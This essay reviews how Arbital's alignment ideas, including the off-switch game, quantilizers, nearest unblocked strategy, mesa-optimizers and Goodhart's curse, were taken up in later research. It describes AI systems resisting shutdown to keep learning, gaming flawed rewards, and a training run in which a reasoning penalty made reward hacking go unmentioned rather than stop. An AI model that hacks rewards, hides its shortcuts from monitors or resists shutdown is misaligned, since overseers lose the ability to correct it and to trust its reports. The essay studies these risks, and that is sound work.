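The simplest reply is that a robot that has really learned what people want shouldn't defer to their mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue this for the case in which the robot knows the action's value exactly, and the example of the toddler in the car makes it hard to dispute. Arbital's page doesn't dispute it. The disagreement is about whether designers can give a robot hypotheses good enough that people should trust its confidence.

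Carey thinks they can't realistically include every possibility that might matter, since reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems would have to use shortcuts, and any shortcut could leave out something important.

The robot could also check itself. Smitha Milli and others in Russell's group proposed that it follow orders for a while, test whether its model predicts them accurately, and defer permanently if it doesn't. This would catch many errors, but not all. In Carey's counterexample, the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one because its model represents them as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time.

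Freedman and Gleave (2022) offer a partial defense in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the forum post that Garber and colleagues cite. They imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the robot proposes an action and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the action is bad, but it would rather stay on and propose something else in the next round. They fix this by letting the human say "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. A human who still chooses shutdown must think that none of the robot's other actions is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

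The fix depends on the human being reliable, which is harder when the robot proposes long plans. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about small steps, but if each question is a burden, the robot will skip some. But they point out that their disobedient robots usually pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the robot takes the rejection as evidence against the plan, which the robot with the cauldron doesn't.

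A commenter on the post made that objection more generally. Human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows how people make them, because it can allow for them when it learns. Fully updated deference becomes a problem when the robot's model of people, or its list of things they might value, is wrong. A coauthor of the post agreed that this is a severe problem and thought it impossible to eliminate such errors completely without simulating human minds. The coauthor preferred to look for methods that still work when the model is somewhat wrong.

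One could also reply that the page's goal is impossible, since any agent that learns from evidence will eventually trust its own conclusions. Arbital's page more or less accepts this for ordinary decision-makers. Its goal is an AI that could believe its reasoning about its goal will come out wrong, even after taking that belief into account. The closest example it gives is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. The page suggests this as a direction for research but doesn't offer a design.

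### Why this page

Formal papers cite the problem partly because it is an objection to a specific model, the off-switch game. Many of Arbital's other warnings are about AI systems that nobody had described in detail, so a researcher could agree with them but have no place in a paper to cite them. The off-switch game has a fixed set of moves and payoffs, and the Arbital page's objection amounts to adding one more move. Carey and Everitt compared several methods for keeping an AI under control, and Garber and colleagues extended the game itself, so both papers had an obvious place to mention the objection.

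Formal papers also had little else to cite for this problem, whereas corrigibility and quantilizers had their own papers. Outside Arbital, the idea that an AI might resist shutdown *in order to* learn appeared only in a sentence in the conclusion of the off-switch paper and, from 2022, in a forum post. Carey's paper did cover wrong hypotheses, and Carey and Everitt cite that paper whenever they cite Arbital.

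Personal connections probably mattered as well. Carey had worked at MIRI, and Russell's group had good reason to follow criticism of its own proposal. Two papers from researchers with these connections don't show that the page was widely read. Neither paper uses the page's mathematics or relies on the page for its theorems.

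## What became of mild optimization?

Mild optimization reached research papers mostly as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses at random among fairly good actions. Researchers who use the idea usually cite Taylor, and few call it "mild optimization". They tend to study only how to limit the damage an agent does when its goal is slightly wrong, whereas Yudkowsky also wanted the agent to stay mild after rewriting itself or building other agents.

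### Why a satisficer isn't enough

Satisficing, the obvious way to stop an agent from trying too hard, allows mild plans but doesn't rule out extreme ones. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, such as 0.95, and extreme plans reach it too.

It also permits waste. Suppose the robot has a plan worth 0.98. As Arbital's *Other-izing* points out, the robot could just as well sometimes follow a worthless plan at random. It could do so 3% of the time, because 0.97 × 0.98 is still slightly more than 0.95.

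Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that a satisficer may not remain one. He calls a way of deciding *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it would approve of building another agent of the same kind, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would also reject building any other kind. Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. If a robot expects a maximizer to reach 0.95, turning itself into a maximizer is an acceptable plan. A "meliorizer", which keeps its current plan until it finds a better one, has the same problem, since becoming a maximizer may well be an improvement.

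Limiting the agent's effort doesn't help much either. LessWrong's page on mild optimization compares such an agent to a very clever but lazy person who builds an AI to do the work. Building the AI takes little effort, but the AI may optimize as hard as it can. A mild agent would therefore have to count the optimization done by anything it builds as part of its own.

Yudkowsky set two conditions for a solution in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). The agent shouldn't try so hard that it finds every loophole in its impact measure, and it shouldn't approve of building agents that optimize harder than it does. He valued mildness partly because an impact measure with a small flaw is more likely to work if the agent isn't optimizing hard against it.

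### How a quantilizer works

Taylor presented the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop of the AAAI conference. A quantilizer needs a utility function and a *trusted distribution*, written γ, which gives each action a probability. For example, γ(a) could be the probability that a person doing the job would take action a. The agent then follows three steps:

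1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

Suppose people fill cauldrons with a jug 50% of the time, a bucket 45%, and a hose almost 5%. One time in a million, someone enchants a broom that makes more brooms and floods the town. The robot's utility function leaves out floods, so it ranks the brooms first, then the hose, the bucket and the jug.

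| q | Jug | Bucket | Hose | Brooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | about 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | never | 50% | about 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | never | never | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | never | never | never | always |

With q = 1, the robot imitates people. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer, which would choose the brooms every time. At values in between, it does the job better than most people would and is still unlikely to flood the town.

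The guarantee follows from the third step. The quantilizer's probability of taking an action, Q(a), is never more than 1/q times the trusted probability:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does in ways the utility function misses, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

so the expected cost of using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand. Designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, or why.

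Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If an agent gave some action a probability of more than γ(a)/q, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the agent would exceed the bound. Any agent that is safe against every possible c must therefore respect the cap on every action. It then maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

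### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is only as useful as the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its risk or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table above, an operator who lowered q from 1 to 0.01 would see faster work at each setting and would probably never see the broom outcome.

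A poorly chosen starting distribution removes most of a quantilizer's protection. In the refereed paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli studied decision rules that tend to seek power under most of the goals they could be given. One of these rules is a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution. The cap still holds for this agent but gives little protection, because a uniform distribution makes seizing a power station as likely as filling a bucket.

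The cap limits good actions as well as bad ones. If a researcher picked at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some cancer, a 0.01-quantilizer based on researchers has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. According to LessWrong's page, a quantilizer will also tend to aim for something less than a good future if such a future is very improbable as things stand.

The bound also covers only one decision. If a robot quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, a disaster that requires two particular steps could become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one in a hundred. Taylor's example was a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but if another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran the result as software, a million of them could encode a dangerous AI.

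A robot that quantilizes over whole plans avoids this, but it may have a vast number of plans to compare. Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm for it. Kosoy shows that the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, at least in worlds with a finite number of states.

Yudkowsky sees the quantilizer's key merit as being that, unlike a satisficer, it isn't indifferent to becoming a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant reply that it has no special reason to build other quantilizers either. These claims about whether a quantilizer would stay mild are compatible, because the protection comes from γ, the distribution of human actions it draws on. A quantilizer rarely builds a maximizer if people rarely do. But if the people it imitates routinely hand their work to software, building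 an agent is an ordinary action, and nothing in the rule favors a mild agent.

### Carey's theorems and games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined when quantilization beats its two extremes, imitation and maximization. Its header lists it as an ICLR conference paper, but it seems to come from SafeML, a workshop at that machine learning conference. Carey had earlier written the counterexamples to the off-switch game.

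In Carey's model, an agent's true performance is U + I, where U is the reward that the designers wrote down and I is everything they left out. The agent also has demonstrations from people, whose average I is no worse than −k. If I can only be zero or negative, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

and no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. The guarantee disappears if I can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Say that people choose action A half the time, with a hidden benefit of 1,000, and action B half the time, with a hidden harm of 1,000. On average, these cancel out. But if B scores slightly higher on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks B and loses 1,000 every time. This doesn't break Taylor's bound, because the people's choices already had an average cost of 500, which their benefits concealed. In such a world, only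 imitation has a guarantee.

In a third case, where hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, either maximizing U or imitating people gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey then tested quantilizers in three games, each with a flawed reward. The goal in Mountain Car is to drive a car to a finish line, but the agent earned reward for being far to the right, so a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill. The goal in Hopper is to make a simulated leg hop forward, but the agent earned reward for leaning forward, so a maximizer fell over. In Video Pinball, a maximizer scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing 380 games of Video Pinball and more of the other two.

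Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because trapping the ball could only make the hidden reward worse. Carey notes that the agents learned from samples and only approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain why the Video Pinball result didn't match the theory. He writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is more favorable than his results.

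### Soft optimization and training penalties

Developers already do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* therefore thinks the important part of Taylor's work was the proof of optimality, not the advice to stay close to a safe policy. The commenter adds that one could build a quantilizer today by sampling many answers from a model considered safe, scoring them, and outputting one from above a chosen percentile.

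But the usual penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer's cap. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages how much the probabilities have changed:

KL = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where π₀ is the original policy and π is the new one. Take a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under π₀. A new policy that raises this to one in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6, yet its risk of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. By this measure, the first policy is much closer to the original, although it can be a hundred times as dangerous. Carey makes a related criticism of methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to people. When there is a continuous range of actions, their losses have no limit.

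Jeremy Gillen's forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) tries to replace the arbitrary choice of q with a measurement. Gillen would first test how well an AI's estimate of human values predicts examples outside its training data, then let the AI optimize only as hard as the measured error allows. In his toy models, the best policy sometimes differs from a quantilizer by also avoiding the highest-scoring plans, because the estimates there are too noisy to trust.

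Gillen admits that the measurement helps little in situations unlike anything in the training data. He also concedes that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests using Turner's attainable utility preservation to penalize plans that gain much more power than expected. One commenter objected that nearly every way of restraining an agent is optimal for *some* worst case. Gillen's proof leaves open which worst case resembles the real one.

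Maier, Maier and David (2025), in the preprint *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about measuring how much optimization is safe. They argue that a trained model always departs from what its developers intended, because the developers can't state their intentions perfectly and training doesn't fully achieve the stated objective. Under strong optimization, this gap can reach a point where a higher score means a worse result, and they think nobody can locate that point in advance. They therefore call for a "principled limit" on optimizing general-purpose AI. Their review of related work covers Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimize it, but doesn't mention quantilizers or mild optimization.

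In 2016, Christiano had questioned the need for a separate theory of mildness. In comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he suggested letting an AI learn from people which plans they would reject, including plans with huge side effects. Researchers could then work on whatever proved hard for the AI to learn. He thought it "weird" to start by solving each problem by hand. RLHF is closer to his approach than to Yudkowsky's, although designers add its penalty by hand as a safeguard because they don't fully trust what the model has learned.

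### Did the theorem displace the page?

Researchers may have cited Taylor's paper instead of Arbital because the paper had a theorem, while Arbital only posed the problem. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Carey credits Taylor with the "first formal proposal" for dealing with agents that exploit a flawed reward, and doesn't cite Arbital. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues cite Taylor's paper, analyze quantilizers whose observed rewards may be false, and thank Taylor for comments. Krakovna therefore already knew the design when her group cited quantilizers in its 2018 work on side effects. The philosopher Iason Gabriel cited them in 2020.

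The dates don't fit so well. MIRI announced Taylor's paper in November 2015, before Yudkowsky's list of open problems, which dates from 15 March 2016. He still described mild optimization there as unsolved and didn't mention quantilizers in that passage. The creation date of *Mild optimization* itself is unknown, so an earlier version may have existed. But Taylor's paper stated the problem itself, based on the familiar idea of satisficing, so later researchers didn't need Arbital to explain what the theorem was for.

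Google DeepMind's 2025 report is a counterexample. It cites a MIRI report for "limited optimization", but that report contains no proofs about the idea. The phrase appears in the title of Taylor's own paper, which has the theorem. An informal discussion can evidently be cited if it appears in a report with named authors and a date.

Some researchers also missed Taylor's quantilization paper, despite its theorem. Carey reports that another group independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a method for planning. Gillen learned of Taylor's "very similar proof" only a few days before posting his own. But he quotes Arbital's page on Goodhart's curse and presents his method as a formal version of a proposal there.

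Arbital's name for the problem has not caught on even on LessWrong, which now hosts the page. The site lists thirty posts under "Mild optimization", ten of them from 2024 or later, and none has that phrase in its title. Six titles mention quantilizers or quantilization, two mention "soft optimization", and three others use "aspiration-based", a newer name for designs that give an agent a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximize.

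## Which Arbital concepts survive under other names?

"Optimization daemons" is the clearest case of an Arbital term being replaced, since the paper that renamed the idea mentions the old term and rejects it. Machine learning researchers still encounter the problem Arbital called nearest unblocked strategy, but they usually call it "reward hacking", a term that leaves out Arbital's main prediction. Goodhart's curse is harder to classify. A later taxonomy covers most of it under an older name and doesn't cite Arbital.

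### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's argument describes a loop. Programmers give an AI a utility function U₁, and the AI's best plan under it, X₁, turns out to be one they dislike. They add a penalty:

U₂ = U₁ + P₁

Here P₁ is a large negative number for every plan in the class the programmers want to forbid, and zero for all others. The AI's behavior improves. Later it becomes more capable, considers plans it couldn't have thought of before, and settles on X₂, which resembles X₁ but falls just outside the class P₁ penalizes. The programmers add a second penalty, P₂, and the same thing happens.

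In the story on Arbital, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalize heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, so it starts looking for a new one. After they forbid it to force drugs on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine for the job, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. After a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage for landladies, and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter, until nobody can edit its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates permanently.

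The period near the end when no problems appear is the worrying part, because developers want their current system to work now and have little reason to look further once a patched system behaves well.

Programmers could try one broad penalty instead of many narrow ones, but Yudkowsky doubts they could write it. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. One instruction would be enough for an AI that fully shared our idea of a bad plan, but for any other AI, a list of examples probably wouldn't cover every case. He would rather have an AI choose from kinds of plan that people have approved than from all plans except those on a forbidden list.

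A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* was less worried, arguing that people who patched the chatbots of the time knew them well enough to write fairly general patches and to see when they should fix the model instead. Language models also handle words like "poisonous" quite well, which weakens the argument that nobody could convey the concept. But an AI that understands a rule may still not follow it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if training rewards success and punishes only the violations a monitor catches, an AI can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around.

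Machine learning researchers commonly call this kind of behavior *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but not its purpose, or *reward hacking*, which usually means doing so to earn reward in training. In a 2016 case, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Both terms describe what an AI does under one fixed goal. Arbital's term adds a prediction about what happens after someone changes the goal. If the designers penalize circling, the agent will probably find another way to collect power-ups before it starts racing properly.

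When a forum user asked for real examples of nearest unblocked strategy, another user suggested specification gaming in general. The first user wanted only cases in which designers blocked one misbehavior and the system moved on to a new one. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, seems to qualify. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each player to hold back part of the fleet as fuel tenders, and it used warships for this. The strategy led to a rule change. According to a forum user who collected the case, Eurisko found a nearby strategy several times after such changes.

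At least one refereed paper uses the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy". In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) consider an AI that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for ways to make money will probably turn up some that it counts as honest and we don't. They call this the "nearest unblocked strategy problem" and credit "Yudkowsky, 2015", presumably the Arbital page. But nobody patches anything in their example, where the constraint is a goal the AI has learned. Without the patching that distinguished it from specification gaming, the phrase has come to mean exploiting loopholes in general.

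Abram Demski, coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, used the phrase on a forum as an objection to impact measures. He observed that some of them have this type of problem because the supposed patch creates a different one once an AI optimizes hard. The gridworld results support this, since the baseline that stopped the agent from blocking a pallet also led it to put the vase back on the belt. Demski thought this was a reason to distrust an impact measure even if nobody could find a specific flaw in it. He preferred mild optimization as a backup, though he granted that a mild agent might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid.

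Christiano doubted that sensible researchers would build such an AI, and commented on the Arbital page that maximizing something and ruling out bad solutions with an "ad hoc penalty term" looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in an older version of the page, preserved in LessWrong's revision history. He wrote that programmers clever enough to give the story a safe ending would hardly be stupid enough to tell an AI to maximize happiness.

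Researchers do use lists of penalties, however. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method in which a judge checks an AI's answers against a growing list of penalties. To keep the list short, the method rejects any proposed penalty that rewords, narrows or broadens an existing one, as well as doubtful cases. If Yudkowsky is right, the next misbehavior will often be similar to one already on the list, so the method would tend to reject a new penalty for it. The method then depends on the judge reading the existing penalties broadly enough to cover the new misbehavior. That is more plausible for penalties in ordinary language than for Arbital's formal ones, and it makes Christiano's "totally doomed" look too strong as well.

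*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

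If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty therefore made shortcuts harder to see but did not reduce their number.

In the passage, Google calls this "unverbalized reward hacking" and doesn't use Arbital's term. Arbital's term still fits closely, because the nearest alternative to taking a shortcut and mentioning it is taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the penalized run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and covers only one round of Yudkowsky's loop. His argument also concerns an AI that searches for a new plan, whereas the training process here may just have made silent shortcuts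 more common.

### Optimization daemons

An *optimization daemon* is an optimizer that emerges from something another process is optimizing. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses human beings as its main example. Natural selection favored DNA that copied itself, and eventually produced brains with goals of their own. At first these goals correlated fairly well with reproduction. Then people began to share knowledge, their abilities grew quickly, and the correlation became unreliable. Yudkowsky worried that an advanced AI might repeat this by optimizing one of its internal systems too hard. In his example, a daemon emerges, takes over the AI, and pursues a goal that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

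He wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever an AI applied optimization pressure:

- The pressure is reliably too weak to produce a daemon. He thought this seemed true of all systems at the time, though nobody could be sure.
- The space of possible solutions is too restricted to contain one.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons. (If someone merely adds a rule against one type, he warns, nearest unblocked strategy may defeat it.)
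- The AI creates only helpers that share its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

In the preprint *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to the ordinary training of neural networks. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that perform well, and they call it the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta".

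Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skillfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Getting the network's own objective to match the training objective is the *inner alignment* problem, and getting the training objective to match what the programmers want is *outer alignment*.

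"Risks from Learned Optimization" explains in a footnote why it uses "mesa-optimizer" instead of Arbital's "optimization daemon." Hubinger and his coauthors consider the daemon framework "potentially misleading" and hope to replace it, because the term came out of discussions of humans and evolution and therefore has anthropomorphic connotations. In the main text, they warn readers not to picture a mesa-optimizer as a subagent inside the network, since it is a network that carries out an optimization process.

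This objection is fair. A reader of Arbital's example could easily imagine a small creature growing inside an AI and seizing control, and might look for a separate part to remove. No such part exists if the whole network is the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues still use evolution as an analogy, but they add that they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

The new framework also changed the problem. Arbital's page is mostly about an advanced AI that creates other optimizers, so two of its four conditions concern what that AI understands or chooses to build. Hubinger and colleagues generally assume that the base optimizer is a simple algorithm, which can't understand the danger or decide to avoid it. That leaves the other two conditions, weak pressure and restricted solutions, and much of their paper is about when training will produce an optimizer. They admit they don't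 know whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent, unsafe goal that worries them.

"Mesa-optimization" became the prevailing term. LessWrong's *Mesa optimization* page gives "Optimization Daemons" as one of two names for earlier work on the concept. The older LessWrong Wiki page, *Optimization daemons*, lists two posts on daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017 and a few other forum posts that used the term. It dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016, a year later than Demski and Garrabrant do. According to both wiki pages, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list in 2003, so Arbital wasn't the first source of the idea.

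Years after "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared, a LessWrong commenter who thought the paper was great guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction to it had been "ah, someone made 'demons' palatable enough to publish". The remark is right about where the idea came from, and the paper had links to MIRI, which supported the research and employed Scott Garrabrant, one of its five authors. But the remark understates the value of the paper's definitions, which let researchers ask whether a given network is an optimizer at all.

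### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*, a result from decision analysis. Suppose an AI must choose among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and its estimates of them are typically off by about 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and its estimates of those are typically off by about 100. None of the estimates is biased, since each is as likely to be too high as too low. But the AI chooses the action with the highest estimate, and if the errors are bell-shaped, it will choose one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. On average, the highest estimate among the bad actions is about 96.

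LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse*, a copy of the Arbital page, applies this to human values. Let V be what people really value and U the measure of it that they manage to give an AI. An AI that looks for the highest U will tend to find options where U is too high compared with V. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to exploit loopholes, because loopholes score well on U. A more capable AI considers more options and so finds smaller loopholes.

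"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes a remedy, which is to distrust very high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the AI's starting beliefs and its estimates of its own errors are correct. If they contain a large mistake, a wide enough search will probably find that mistake too.

Treating U as an uncertain estimate has a similar weakness. The programmers have to formally define what the AI is estimating, which Yudkowsky calls T. Learning brings U closer to T, but it can't correct any difference between T and V. Once the AI is sure of T, it learns nothing more from people's objections, which is the problem of fully updated deference again.

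Yudkowsky admits that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "in a convincing way", and he includes another user's counterexample, in which the measure and the true value are correlated and both follow a bell curve. In that case, choosing the highest measure is still the best way to get a high true value. The true value will be lower than the measure suggests, but probably still very high.

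The preprint *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. Most of the examples on the Arbital page fit one of the four.

| Type | How the measure fails | Example on Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the item's value |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the measure no longer works | An AI that maximizes smiles makes tiny molecular smiley faces |
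| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal | None |
| Adversarial | Other people have goals of their own and respond to the measure | Accountants adjust a bank's books to meet a capital rule |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal type with windmills. Building many of them where a model predicts strong wind may change the wind and make the model inaccurate.

For the regressional type, they use a simple formula:

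M = G + noise

where M is the measure and G is the goal. If G and the noise vary equally and follow bell curves, an option that scores 10 above average on M will on average be 5 above average on G. That is disappointing but still an improvement, which agrees with the counterexample on Arbital. The smiley faces are different, because there the relationship between smiles and happiness breaks down altogether. The taxonomy therefore explains part of what Yudkowsky left open, since ordinary noise mostly costs some value, while the extremal type can turn a high score into a disaster. The example of the ten actions doesn't fit their formula, however. Its errors are much larger for the bad actions, whereas the formula gives every option the same kind of noise.

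*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by Manheim and Garrabrant, has seven references, none of them to Arbital or to anything by Yudkowsky. Two are LessWrong posts, so the paper wasn't avoiding informal sources. One of those posts is Garrabrant's first version of the taxonomy, from 30 December 2017. Garrabrant had probably seen the Arbital term "Goodhart's Curse" by then. A forum post from that autumn, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, uses the term in its title and has a comment copied from the Arbital page, and MIRI linked to the post in its December fundraising appeal. That makes independent rediscovery unlikely, but it doesn't show that the paper's four categories came from Arbital, where nothing like them appears.

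Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's Curse" stayed in use. The 2019 forum post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* defines it as he does, and Jeremy Gillen quoted the Arbital page in 2023.

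## Do the concepts depend too much on expected utility?

Some of Arbital's concepts depend on expected utility, but its best-known warnings mostly don't. Utility indifference makes no sense for an AI whose goals can't be given numerical values, but nearest unblocked strategy and Goodhart's curse apply to any powerful search with a slightly wrong target. Critics have found real flaws in Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, although none has shown that his conclusion is false.

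### The coherence argument

Suppose a robot prefers wine to water, soup to wine, and water to soup, and will pay one coin for any swap it likes. It starts with water and ten coins. It pays a coin for wine, another for soup, and a third for water. It then has the same water but only seven coins, and a trader could repeat the swaps until the robot had no coins left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

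No set of utilities fits the robot's preferences, because wine would need a higher utility than water, soup a higher one than wine, and water a higher one than soup. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a traveler with circular preferences among three Californian cities spends $150 on taxis and ends up where they started.

This shows only that preferences shouldn't go in circles. Expected utility also requires a consistent way of weighing chances, which Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing is worth 0, the two preferences require

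u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M)

0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M)

Doubling the second line gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump too. Someone with the 50% chance of $1 million pays a penny to swap it for the 45% chance of $5 million. A coin flip then decides whether the gamble goes ahead. If it does, they have a 90% chance of $5 million, and they pay another penny to swap back to what is now a certain $1 million. But someone who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, so they would lose no money but would keep the gamble they liked less.

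Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not theorems. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but says he can't reduce that theorem to a simple demonstration.

The rest of the argument is that, as an AI system develops, training, programmers and the AI's own attempts to improve itself should all tend to remove behavior that plainly wastes resources. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so Arbital claims only that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence, because anything simple enough for them to spot would also be easy for the AI to fix.

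The page lists several ways this could fail. Someone might make a fixed algorithm powerful by running it on vast amounts of hardware while preventing it from changing itself. There might also be a better decision theory that nobody has thought of. Elsewhere on Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization. He therefore warned against making coherence a "load bearing premise" of any safety method without further safeguards. The warning applies to designs that are safe only if the AI is a maximizer, not to imagining a maximizer to find flaws in a design.

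### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that every possible agent maximizes some utility function. To construct one, let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function gives twitching a score of 1 at every step and gives no other behavior a higher score. Nobody can money-pump this robot, and it has no incentive to gather resources or guard its off switch. Knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility therefore tells us very little about whether it is dangerous.

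The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories rather than to final outcomes. The robot that ends up with three fewer coins may have got what it wanted if it wanted to swap one drink for another all afternoon. Similarly, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that an airline hasn't money-pumped a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

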